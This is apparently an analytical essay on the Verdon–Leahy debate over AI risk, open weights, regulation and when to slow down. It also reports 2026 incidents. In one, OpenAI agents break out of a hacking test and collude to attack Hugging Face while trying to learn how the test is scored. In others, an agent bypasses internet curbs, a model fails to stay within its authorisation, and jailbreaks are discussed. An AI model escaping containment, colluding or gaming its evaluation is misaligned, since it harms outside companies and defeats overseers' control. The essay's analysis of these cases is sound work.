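The attacker has an average of 9 usable flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. So as everyone's AI improves, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Even at 99%, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. The defender also has to repair every machine in time, which hospitals and small firms often fail to do.

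Verdon's case for openness depends on defence having the advantage over attack in every field where failure would be fatal. He could reply that keeping AI in a few hands also favours attack, because a government that alone had strong AI would have an overwhelming advantage over its own citizens.

Both positions assume that the AIs do what their owners want. Hotz, like Verdon, had argued that with many AIs competing, none could dominate the rest. Leahy answered that if nobody solved the technical problem of controlling them, very capable AIs would fight or bargain among themselves and leave people out. He pointed out that horses didn't do well once people stopped needing them for transport. If he is right, competition between AIs that nobody can control would do little to protect people.

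### What Leahy would do

The Machine Learning Street Talk chapter on what Leahy would do lasts seven minutes. In the passages listeners wrote down, he wanted governments to start on policy and better institutions immediately, and he didn't want developers to publish systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He had told Hotz that he favoured a limit on computing power and at least a few years to understand what people were dealing with.

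Andrea Miotti, Leahy's colleague at Conjecture, and Akash Wasil described a fuller version in *Taking control* (2023). They proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. A single international institution would do the most advanced research and could order a halt in an emergency. Companies working near the limit would have to show their systems were safe before going further, much as drug companies do with new medicines. Most AI developers would never come close to the cap. Like the monopoly on force, the proposal takes one dangerous activity out of the competition and leaves companies free to compete over the rest.

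Even Mowshowitz thought Verdon had asked Leahy excellent questions and that many of them lacked good answers. In the conversation on X the next day, Verdon said he thought his opponents could never answer the question of who keeps the controller in check. He suspected that those who complained about the concentration of power wanted that power for themselves and their friends.

Democracies partly guard against abuse by dividing power between courts, parliaments and voters, and an authority that may only count chips in large data centres is less dangerous than one that may read everybody's messages. But the remit may not stay narrow. Suppose the cap covers training runs using more than 10,000 chips, and better methods halve the number of chips needed each year. After ten years, about ten chips would do the same job. The authority would then have to inspect small offices as well as data centres,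 or give up enforcing the cap. Leahy himself had told Hotz that an undiscovered method might need no more computing power than a mobile phone has. If so, a cap can allow time to solve the control problem, but it can't keep dangerous AI out of people's hands for good.

As with the secret of the vacuum device, Leahy distrusts existing institutions yet wants to give new ones more power. He would say this is why institutions have to improve first. Verdon could ask what should happen in the meantime. Leahy could either trust present governments or wait for better ones, and neither option is comfortable.

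### Evidence since the debate

Since 2024, companies have released some models with open weights, which is close to what Verdon wanted. Anyone can download the numbers that make such a model work and run it on their own computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and says the gap has been stable for several years. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave the leading closed model a score of 58, while SiliconANGLE reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026. The letter argued that closed models can also fail or be broken into. Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells chips to people who run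 open models. The small gap supports Verdon's claim that rivals can keep power spread out, but it also means that limiting only the leading companies would delay a dangerous capability by perhaps half a year. Astral Codex Ten is less worried, reasoning that if the closed models were safe, their makers would have those months to prepare, and that defenders would have the advantage afterwards.

Anthropic's decision of February 2026 supports Leahy's argument. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In line with the logic of the table above, competition led a company that presents itself as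 unusually careful to remove a safeguard. Companies can still stop when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training later in the year, but they decide when and how. Verdon could fairly say that a careful company that stops alone only gives the lead to a careless one. Leahy would agree and conclude that the limit has to bind all of them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies joined voluntarily and nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it morally binding. Because the accord is such light regulation, Verdon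 has little to object to except that it is an agreement between government and the biggest AI firms, whose cooperation he had warned about. It doesn't burden small competitors as long as it stays voluntary, but a law that copied it would be harder for a start-up to comply with than for the six signatories. Verdon had also expected customers to demand independent auditors, and here a president backed the demand. From Leahy's side, the companies have accepted that they need limits but nobody has the job of enforcing them, so a signatory that fell behind could drop its promises as Anthropic dropped its own.

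## When to slow down

Verdon and Leahy agreed, at least in principle, that people should improve their institutions before technology becomes too dangerous for them, but they disagreed about when to start. They discussed this near the end of the debate, in a nine-minute chapter that Machine Learning Street Talk titled "Existential Risks and Future Planning" (starting at 2:32:50).

The listener's notes paraphrase the exchange. Leahy warned of what would happen if nobody worked on policy or better institutions. Verdon agreed that people should do all of that but said it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon said only that he didn't think it was now, and Leahy shouted that he didn't have a plan. They then moved on to other topics.

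The listener counted Leahy's question among the worst arguments of the debate, because nobody can give a date for a problem that hasn't arrived. But Leahy had also asked how people would know. Verdon could have answered that without a date by naming a sign that would change his mind, though in the listener's account he didn't.

### The two arguments in steps

Verdon said so little that his case for waiting needs some help from the listener, who shared his conclusion and gave more reasons for it:

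1. AI's abilities grow gradually, so a dangerous ability will first appear in a weak form.
2. People will notice it while it is still weak.
3. They will then have time to write rules and enforce them.
4. Rules written later will be better, because people will understand what they are regulating, while rules written now will mostly protect the biggest companies.
5. So people should wait for the sign.

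The fourth step is Verdon's own, from his interviews. The listener supplied the first three. Leahy's case runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before its makers lose control of it.
2. The first unmistakable sign may therefore come too late, or be the catastrophe itself.
3. Good institutions take years to build.
4. Nobody gets a second try after an extinction.
5. So people should start building them now.

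These arguments differ over lengths of time. Let W be the time between the first clear sign and the danger, N the time people need to notice the sign and agree on what it means, and B the time they need to build an institution that can act. Waiting is safe only if

W > N + B

Suppose the sign comes three years before the danger, people argue about it for one year, and the institution takes five years to build. The institution will then be ready three years too late. If people had built it beforehand, they would have two years to spare.

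History suggests B can be long. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, but governments didn't set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, until 1957. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, because governments signed it only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. It required them to cut the main ozone-depleting gases by about half, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those gases out completely. But they already had a framework for a treaty when the sign came. Chemists had warned about the gases in 1974, and in March 1985, two months before the report on the hole, governments signed a convention in Vienna on how to cooperate over ozone, though it didn't limit any gas.

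The Vienna convention also shows that governments can prepare without slowing anything down. They can hire inspectors, make companies report accidents and work out with other governments how to verify a halt. According to the listener's paraphrase, Verdon thought it was too early even for policy and better institutions, which is harder to defend than opposing a halt.

Verdon's best defence is that creating institutions early has risks of its own. In his interview with Manifold, his fear of an AI cartel had become a fear of a world government taking over the leading laboratories, and he said he would rather die than let that happen. Someone who thinks a new agency could easily grow into this has to weigh the risk that rules come too late against the risk that they lead to tyranny. The risk of tyranny looks small for an office that can only collect accident reports.

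### Overpopulation on Mars and a comet

The listener compared worrying about AI in 2024 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison the AI researcher Andrew Ng made well known in 2015. When a commenter called it a very old, very bad argument, the listener half agreed. They said it was meant only to illustrate their view that by the time Mars is crowded, the world will have changed so much that today's plans would be of little use.

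This is true of Mars because crowding is slow and easy to measure. A settlement of 1,000 people growing by 3% a year would take more than 230 years to reach a million, and censuses would reveal the growth long before then. If the settlement doubled every six months, it would reach a million in five years, and planning ahead would look sensible. The comparison therefore suits AI only if dangerous abilities grow slowly relative to how fast governments act, and if somebody is measuring them.

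The commenter, who sided with Leahy, answered that if NASA found a comet big enough to cause a mass extinction, with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, nobody sensible would put off thinking about it until it was about to hit. The physics supports this, because a comet is much easier to deflect early. To shift it by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, a spacecraft has to change the comet's speed by roughly that distance divided by the time left. This treats the comet's path as a straight line, which is close enough here. The change needed is about 2 millimetres a second a century ahead, but about 20 centimetres a second, a hundred times as much, one year ahead.

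Astronomers, however, can calculate a comet's path and refine the estimate with further observations. In February 2025 they put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and within a week new observations had reduced it to almost nothing. Waiting was the right response, because observing the asteroid took little effort and seven years remained. Nobody can calculate a path like this for AI. The commenter judged that the real danger was decades away at most and that humanity's chance of surviving it was about 10% or lower, and no comparable observations can settle whether that is right.

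Another commenter rewrote the Mars comparison. In this version, humanity is sending its whole population to Mars. Someone asks whether there is any oxygen and suggests working on spacesuits, and someone else says they'll figure it out when they arrive. The planet is deadly from the first minute, so nobody can learn from a mild case. The listener thought AI would produce mild cases first, and in 2026 it produced something like a mild case.

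### What a usable trigger would need

The listener had said in 2024 that if an AI trained and told to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, people would probably need to slow down and figure out what had happened. This is a better answer to Leahy than the one Verdon gave. People could observe the hacking, and it would be alarming because nothing in the task called for it.

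A trigger is useful only if somebody can see it before the harm is done, has a reason to report it, and has agreed beforehand what happens next. It also can't give too many false alarms. Suppose one new model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 9 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. Companies would soon get used to explaining the alarms away.

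The American government had a version of this problem in mid-2026, when it suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later reinstated them. Leahy told Modern CTO that the White House's stated reason for withdrawing Fable was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things it isn't supposed to do. A group of technologists called this unfair in an open letter, since every model has jailbreaks and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Leahy thought this made the situation worse. He was right that a fault shared by every product doesn't make any of them safe. But if every model has jailbreaks, finding one in another model doesn't help anyone decide when to slow down, because the same reasoning would have justified stopping in 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

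When to slow down also depends on the kind of danger. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Mowshowitz argued that hacking gives gradual warning, because AIs will be able to break into badly protected targets before well protected ones. He thought biology was closer to all or nothing. The arithmetic of epidemics shows why. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 people dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each infects 1.1 others, the fiftieth round of infections alone has nearly 12,000 cases, and the outbreak keeps growing until immunity or public health measures stop it. A small change in the germ can therefore turn a local outbreak into a pandemic, with very little in between to serve as a warning. Mowshowitz's rough estimate of the chance of a serious biological incident within a year was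 about 5%.

He also named two conditions under which he would start campaigning for a global pause. One is AI taking over AI research on a large scale, so that each model helps build a better one. The other is a biological or cyber danger that defenders can't beat by releasing a better model first. These are more precise than anything Verdon or Leahy offered in the debate, but outsiders would struggle to see the first, because it would happen inside the companies. It would work as a trigger only if the companies were already required to report it.

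### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be mostly trying to find out how the test was scored.

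This resembles the listener's trigger, since agents with a set task left the place where they were meant to stay and went after the machinery of the test. There are also important differences:

- The listener imagined an AI playing a harmless game. OpenAI was testing hacking, so breaking into computers was the skill that the agents were supposed to show, though not against a real company.
- The listener imagined an exotic escape, by strange manipulation of bits or even cosmic rays. According to Mowshowitz, the test environment simply had access to the internet, and nobody checked on it for a week.
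- The listener's AI only hacked its own computer, while OpenAI's agents harmed another company and worked together to do it.

Someone who wanted to carry on could therefore argue that the trigger hadn't been met, because the agents were doing more or less what OpenAI had set them to do in a poorly contained environment. Mowshowitz sided with those who wanted to stop, who could argue that it had been met by something more serious than the listener had imagined. He said that if anyone had asked the model whether the attack served its user, it would have correctly answered no within seconds, but it never checked. He cared much more that the agents tried at all than how far they got.

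The attack supports the first step of the argument for waiting. A dangerous ability appeared in a limited form, the world survived it, and independent investigators published an account within weeks. Mowshowitz, who fears AI as much as Leahy does, was almost grateful that the failure was such an easy and preventable one. He also saw that carelessness on this scale gave people an excuse to learn nothing, since they could blame OpenAI and assume a competent company would be fine.

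The incident gives less support to the second step, that people will notice in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage. If people need nine days from the start of a three-day attack to trace it, the warning has to come well before anything that can't be undone.

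Verdon can claim some support from the episode too. He argued in 2024 that safety research can create the dangers it studies, and he told Manifold that Anthropic had brought the suspension of Fable on itself by training a model on offensive hacking. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of a dangerous ability, and without the test the attack wouldn't have happened that week. But the model would still have had the ability, and OpenAI might have first learnt about it after selling the model to the public.

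### What OpenAI did next

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in its safety rules. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

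OpenAI had a trigger of the recommended kind, written down in advance and tied to something measurable, and acted when it was met. But it paused briefly and restricted access, and the model still came out within two days of getting the label. This might have been reasonable if the safeguards were good, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they were, because OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the test and chose the remedy itself.

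A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

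The listener had predicted that people would keep re-evaluating the situation and act accordingly, and this comes fairly close. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars stopped profitable work because of warning signs, though no law required it to. Yet the next escape came only 23 days after the largest training run restarted, so the first round of safeguards evidently hadn't solved the problem. The promise to resume when confident is also vague in the same way as "far too early", since it doesn't specify what would make OpenAI confident.

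### Slowing down by how much

Before September, some people in the industry had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Cognitive Revolution quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that he had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball wanted to limit future acceleration, so his signature did not imply agreement with Leahy, who wanted companies to stop short of superintelligence.

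On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hadn't signed the open letter, but he now agreed and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. The other two steps require rivals and governments to act together.

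Amodei, who heads one of the AI companies involved, also wrote that AI systems improving their own successors "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, the first of Mowshowitz's conditions for a pause is at least beginning to be met, though Amodei's own proposals are much milder than a pause. People who set a condition for acting in advance often find that it is met gradually and that no particular day seems like the day to act.

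Mowshowitz thinks that delaying public releases is the wrong way to slow down. Delays may not slow research, and they widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can see. He fears that each model will train the next in cycles that shrink from a month to a week, so he would limit training runs and the computing power companies can use on unreleased models. By this standard, OpenAI's September pause of training did more for safety than its decision to shelve a release.

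He also argues that a short delay would sacrifice little. If someone in 2020 had offered a deal that always limited people to models three months behind the best ones, in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe, he would have accepted at once, because the same future would arrive three months later. If output grows by 5% a year, a three-month delay leaves it about 1.2% lower at any given time. If output doubles every year, the delay leaves it about 16% lower. So the delay should matter much only to people who expect explosive progress, which is what the safety camp worries about.

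Verdon told Manifold that nobody can even estimate the reward people would give up by killing AI "in the womb". That is an argument against ending AI for good, and people would give up far less in a delay of a few months unless progress is extremely fast. But if progress is that fast, a weak ability probably becomes a deadly one quickly too, which makes waiting for a sign more dangerous. Verdon can't easily hold both that change will be gradual enough to give good warning and that it will be fast enough to make every month valuable. He also has a separate reason to reject a delay, which is that others might not join it.

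### What the two men say now

Manifold asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause if the United States did. Verdon said that even if the two countries made a deal, both would secretly carry on because there was too much to gain. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he thinks have no use except destruction. The interview took place in the same week as the trouble over Fable, and his opinion on timing had moved only a little in more than two years. He said he had once favoured pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was needed, and that there might be room for some AI regulation. But he thought no existing proposal had the right scope, and that it was best to have no regulation "for now", until people worked out how the technology works.

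In the same interview Verdon came close to naming a sign that it is time to slow down. He said today's AIs have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because each one starts up with notes, does some work and shuts down. If that changed, they might come to want to survive. Leahy would probably treat such a change as a reason to stop. Verdon concluded instead that people who talk of unplugging machines and bombing data centres would then be creating the conflict they fear.

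Leahy told Modern CTO that developing AI was like driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. The driver can stop until he knows where the cliff is, or go so slowly that he could never fall off, and Leahy would stop. ControlAI wants governments to outlaw the creation of superintelligence, then agree on a system in which the United States and China check on each other. The system is meant to address Verdon's worry about secret work, but it would do so only if inspectors could find that work. Leahy would leave alone other kinds of AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and said he was open to changing where the line is drawn as people learn more.

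Leahy's line is hard to apply. ControlAI borrows its definition from a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Leahy summarised as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He admitted that this was broad but said it had to be, because nobody knows where the real line is. A developer can't safely test whether a system could topple the government, so in practice officials would need a substitute such as computing power or scores on hacking tests, and they would again have to choose a trigger that might be too high or too low. The fog comparison also leaves out the other drivers, and Leahy wants the ban to be international because of them.

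Until people understand AI better, Verdon would hold off on regulating it, while Leahy would ban the most powerful systems. In 2023 Leahy guessed that physicists might explain neural networks in about ten years, but in 2026, speaking hypothetically about how to control a superintelligence, he mentioned three generations of the greatest mathematicians, scientists and philosophers. He also repeated Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside these networks. If companies keep building new systems faster than researchers can explain the old ones, the conditions for introducing Verdon's rules or lifting Leahy's ban may never be met.

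## Where the exchange stalled

Verdon and Leahy reached the practical question that divided them most, when to slow down, only near the end of the debate. They had spent much of the earlier time trying to get answers out of each other.

### How they spent the time

The debate ran for 2 hours and 38 minutes before the closing reflections, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter marks. The table groups the chapters by subject.

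| Subject | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening remarks | 2 | 1% |
| Bans and leaded petrol | 24 | 15% |
| Vacuum collapse, aliens and risk tolerance | 10 | 7% |
| Growth, values and morality | 38 | 24% |
| Chapter titled "AI discussion" | 5 | 3% |
| War, fighter jets, offence and defence | 21 | 13% |
| Leahy's proposals, institutions and regulation | 49 | 31% |
| Existential risks and future planning | 9 | 6% |

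The debaters spent fifteen and a half minutes on the first question, whether to ban any technology at all, which is three times the length of the chapter on AI. The AI chapter starts almost an hour into the debate, and the chapter on existential risks starts after two and a half hours. The listener who took notes counted only five to ten minutes of real discussion in the existential risks chapter before the speakers digressed to rocket flight paths and Neanderthals.

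However, the labels are the host's, and they understate how much of the debate was about AI and extinction. One of the F-16 questions was about an AI that could design the jet. A false vacuum collapse would be an existential catastrophe, so the two men had been discussing extinction since about the half-hour mark. If AI filled half of the 70 minutes on war, weapons and regulation, it took up almost a third of the debate. Leahy would not have considered the rest off topic either, because he had said that he cared about technology in general. Machine Learning Street Talk had advertised a debate on "technology, AI policy, and human values", which fits what the two men discussed, but the argument about AI safety did not start until well into the debate.

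### Whether to ban anything

Leahy raised the subject of bans at 5:08, a minute and a half into the debate. According to the listener, his questions were fairly direct and Verdon evaded them. The listener later guessed that Verdon took about ten minutes to respond at all. Leahy wrote afterwards about opponents who take 20 minutes to answer a simple yes or no. If he meant this question, the two estimates put Verdon's answer between 15 and 25 minutes into the recording. The listener paraphrased the answer as yes, some technologies might deserve a ban.

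Verdon could have answered Leahy's question with one example, nerve gas, and moved on within a minute. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has outlawed nerve gas since 1997, and few people in any movement object. He probably hesitated because he expected Leahy to ask next about banning AI. He probably also expected that a short clip of the founder of a movement named after acceleration endorsing a ban would spread further than his reasons.

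Verdon's answer committed him to very little. It's true if even one invention, past or future, deserves a ban, and it leaves open which one, who decides and on what evidence. But it did rule out the view that people should always be free to build and share everything, so Leahy could ask where the exceptions lay. The next two chapters look like attempts to find out. Verdon and Leahy could have agreed on a rule somewhere between leaded petrol, a mistake people could correct, and a vacuum collapse, which nobody could correct. No one recorded such an agreement.

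### Questions that begin with "if"

Leahy later explained that he often argues in the form "if X, then Y", and that people hear "X is true" and reply that it isn't. He mentioned an internet story, probably invented, that usually has an interviewer ask a prisoner how he would feel if he hadn't eaten breakfast that morning. The prisoner keeps insisting that he did eat it.

Leahy gave the example of asking somebody who doubts that AGI is dangerous whether they would agree that nobody should open-source it if it were. He wrote that more than one of his opponents had said no, so there was no point in arguing with them about the danger. If an opponent says yes, an argument about the danger could change their mind. They can say yes without believing that AGI is dangerous, just as people can agree to leave a building if it catches fire without thinking that it's on fire.

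Asking first whether an opponent would publish regardless of the danger saves time only if the question is quick. Suppose a proper argument about the danger takes 60 minutes and one opponent in ten would publish regardless. Skipping the question then wastes an average of 6 minutes per debate, so a 2-minute question is worth asking. A 15-minute question, about as long as the chapter on bans, is worth asking only if more than a quarter of opponents would publish regardless. Leahy admitted that an opponent who takes 20 minutes to answer can "run out the clock".

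Someone can also have a good reason to answer no. Verdon feared concentrated control of AI more than wide access to it, so he could have said that AGI was dangerous but that open release was still safer than leaving it to a government or a cartel. Leahy would then have been right to stop arguing about whether AGI was dangerous. The two could have debated which danger was greater, and evidence could have changed either man's mind about that.

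### Why Verdon disputed the premises

Leahy's method works only if his opponent will accept a premise for the sake of argument, and Verdon distrusts people who ask him to do that. In the conversation on X that AlphaGrowth transcribed, Verdon said that effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) start from "crazy sci fi based priors", meaning far-fetched initial beliefs. He said they reason carefully from these and then challenge everyone else to find a flaw in the logic. In his view, the flaw was in the priors, and most of his arguments with these groups broke down there.

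Verdon had been through something similar in quantum computing, where theorists had told him to prove that a quantum program would be faster before getting excited about it. He preferred to let a computer search through many short programs and keep whatever worked. He said deep learning had succeeded this way, although people barely understood why it worked.

This is a fair complaint about forecasts, because a valid argument from a false premise gives no reason to believe its conclusion. But Leahy was often testing Verdon's principles, and an unrealistic case can do that. Galileo argued against the idea that heavier objects fall faster by imagining a heavy stone tied to a light one. If the idea were true, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair weighs more and so should fall faster. He could see the contradiction without dropping anything. Verdon also used a hypothetical when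 he asked about dangerous aliens.

Verdon had a better reason to suspect a trap, since "dangerous" can mean many things. Somebody might agree not to publish an AI that would kill millions, then be called inconsistent for publishing one that helps people commit fraud. Leahy could have prevented this by specifying the amount of danger, for example by asking whether Verdon would publish a model that had a 1% chance of leading to a million deaths. That is 10,000 deaths on average, which Verdon could have weighed against the lives the model might save or the harm that secrecy might do.

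The audience didn't know what the questions were for either. Leahy told them the purpose of the F-16 question only after asking it. Mowshowitz, who already knew Leahy's position, thought it appropriate that the first two hours examined Verdon's views far more than Leahy's. A listener who didn't know it heard questions with no obvious purpose and replies that didn't answer them. An X user who had watched the debate that day saw neither problem and told Verdon that he had been "so incredibly patient".

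### Modest claims and strong ones

According to Mowshowitz, both men often used the phrase "bait and switch". It originally described shops that advertise a cheap product to draw customers in and then try to sell them a more expensive one. In an argument, the bait is a claim everybody accepts, and the switch is to a much bolder claim that the speaker treats as already agreed.

Mowshowitz connected it with "motte and bailey", a term the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced in 2005. In many medieval castles, people preferred to live in the bailey, a courtyard that was hard to defend, and retreated to the motte, a mound with a cramped but safe tower, when attackers came. Shackel applied the term to writers who make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when somebody objects, and return to the bold one when the critic has gone. Mowshowitz thought Verdon did this repeatedly, saying things like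 "all we are saying is" within a few minutes of claims that went much further.

In the conversation on X, Verdon said that people should "just let the free market do its thing", and that politicians should stop adding exceptions to capitalism and get out of its way. Later he said he accepted some control from above, provided it was very light. Leahy could agree with the later statement about most of the economy, and even about most AI, but not with the earlier one. The two are compatible if the earlier one was a slogan, and anybody who talks for hours without notes will exaggerate. But an opponent who objects to the slogan is told that Verdon only meant light controls, while listeners who like the slogan still take it at face value.

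Leahy's case also had a modest and a strong version. The modest version was that a civilisation that never tries to be careful will eventually destroy itself, which a person could accept without worrying about any existing machine. The strong version was that AI is close enough to being a technology that could destroy civilisation that governments should act now. The listener complained that Leahy assumed the strong version when he should have argued for it. If Verdon expected agreement with the modest version to be treated as agreement with the strong one, it made sense for him to hold back.

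They also used the word "plan" differently. Near the end of the debate, Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have one. In the conversation on X, Verdon said that doomers wanted an exact plan for controlling everything, which was impossible, and that people could only hope for a control loop fast and clever enough to adjust as things changed. But Leahy had asked only how anybody would know when to start. A thermostat is a control loop that works without a weather forecast, but somebody still has to choose the temperature at which the heating comes on. Verdon's control loop would therefore need the kind of threshold that Leahy wanted him to name.

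### What the host could have done

Scarfe seldom intervened. The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk find both speakers' views extreme, and he may not have wanted to look like a judge. But he could have insisted on an answer without favoring one. When Verdon didn't answer the F-16 question, Leahy had to keep demanding an answer himself, which is hard to do without sounding like a bully. For Scarfe, pressing Verdon would have been a normal part of moderating. Two minutes into the question about bans, he could have asked Verdon to say yes, no, or what the answer depended on.

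Firm moderation doesn't always help, however. *debate experiments at the curve lessonline and manifest*, an organiser's account of trying different formats, describes two debates at The Curve, an AI conference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts very rapid AI progress, debated the more sceptical computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. The organiser moderated more strongly than usual and gave each speaker blocks of time to lead, but both debates still took a long time to reach what the organiser called the "meat". Ball and Weil said they hadn't really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also weren't interested in being moderated, so Ball spent more time defending himself than the organiser would have liked.

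The organiser had more success with a panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, whose company runs the LessOnline conference, asked the panel whatever he wanted to know, and the organiser only had to guard his time. The organiser now thinks the choice of questioner matters most, and that a good one makes speakers deal with difficult questions. This is one person's impression of a handful of events, but it suggests a problem with the debate between Verdon and Leahy. Leahy was that sort of questioner, but he was also a contestant, so Verdon had good reason to treat his questions as attacks.

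Debaters also worry about how they look to the audience, and the organiser thought this stopped them from admitting mistakes. One format meant to fix this was modelled on a royal court, where a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions. The knights seemed less attached to their positions than debaters usually are. Each of these debates lasted about ten minutes, less time than Verdon and Leahy spent on bans.

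### The question about bans, done differently

The following conversation is invented, but it stays close to positions the two men have taken. In it, unlike in the debate, Scarfe begins by giving each man a minute to say where he thinks the other is wrong.

Leahy says that some inventions are too dangerous to publish, that AGI will probably be one of them, and that governments should start building institutions now to handle it. Verdon agrees that some inventions are too dangerous to publish, but he doubts that AGI is one and fears those institutions more than AI. This exchange makes the chapter on bans unnecessary, because it includes the answer that Leahy took at least ten minutes to get from Verdon.

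Leahy asks whether Verdon would still want an AI model to be open if it let any competent chemist make nerve gas in a garage. He says the question is hypothetical and a yes won't count as admitting that AI is dangerous. Verdon asks how much the model helps and whether the police and hospitals have it too. Leahy says it helps the chemist enormously and does very little for a hospital full of casualties. Verdon says he would then keep it closed, and that anyone who released it should be liable for the deaths. Leahy replies that no company could pay for thousands of deaths, and that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so somebody has to check it before release.

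Verdon and Leahy have now found a disagreement, perhaps five minutes in. Verdon can ask who does the checking, who oversees the checkers, and how a start-up could afford it. Leahy has to answer or give up his proposal, and he can ask what Verdon would do about the nerve gas instead.

Neither man had much incentive to talk like this in public. Verdon would have had to tell his followers at the outset that acceleration has exceptions. Leahy would have had to start by defending a powerful new authority to people who already distrusted the existing ones, instead of spending two hours asking about Verdon's philosophy.

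## What commentators concluded

Listeners disagreed about who came off better, partly because some asked whose arguments were right and others asked whom the audience would side with afterwards. There is no known audience vote, so nobody can settle the second question. There is also no known press review, and no known detailed assessment by an e/acc supporter. Almost all the detailed verdicts come from LessWrong, where many people share Leahy's fears.

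Praise for Leahy was to be expected on that forum, so criticism of him there carries more weight. Opinion may well have favored Verdon on X, where he had built his following. The user who praised Verdon's patience the day after the release was speaking to him in a live conversation on X, a very friendly setting for him.

The host didn't pick a winner. In Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, Leahy "challenges" Verdon on a range of claims while Verdon "provides insights" into his movement's philosophy. The tone is even-handed, but the summary describes Leahy examining Verdon. The map of the debate that the show credited to the Society Library wasn't meant as a verdict. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce took the library's motto from Benjamin Franklin's description of his debating club, which was to inquire "without fondness for dispute or desire of victory". She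 said her organisation's job was not to help anyone win an argument, or to bring two strangers' opinions together on the spot.

### Mowshowitz and the three Verdons

Mowshowitz, who fears AI much as Leahy does, called the debate a good discussion, as did both participants. He had expected Verdon to be unreasonable but found him so only some of the time. To keep track, he split Verdon into three characters and gave each a joke name built on "Based Beff Jezos" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves).

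The first was "Actually Based", and Mowshowitz liked him. This Verdon "talks price", by which Mowshowitz meant that he accepts that there are trade-offs and argues about how much of one thing to give up for another. He took several positions further than Mowshowitz would, but Mowshowitz, who is keen on most technology, still felt closer to him than to mainstream opinion. Mowshowitz thought this Verdon was wrong about some central things but would happily have worked with him.

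The second was bolder, got carried away with physics metaphors, and presented his strong claims as if they were the first's modest ones. Mowshowitz wanted him to either stand by each claim or drop it, but would still have welcomed him into a civil conversation. The third, the "Caustic" one, posted on Twitter. Mowshowitz described him as a lying, raging troll who had attracted a crowd of malcontents with many different reasons for using the e/acc label. He did not appear in the debate, and Mowshowitz thought the conversation was less dramatic and more useful without him.

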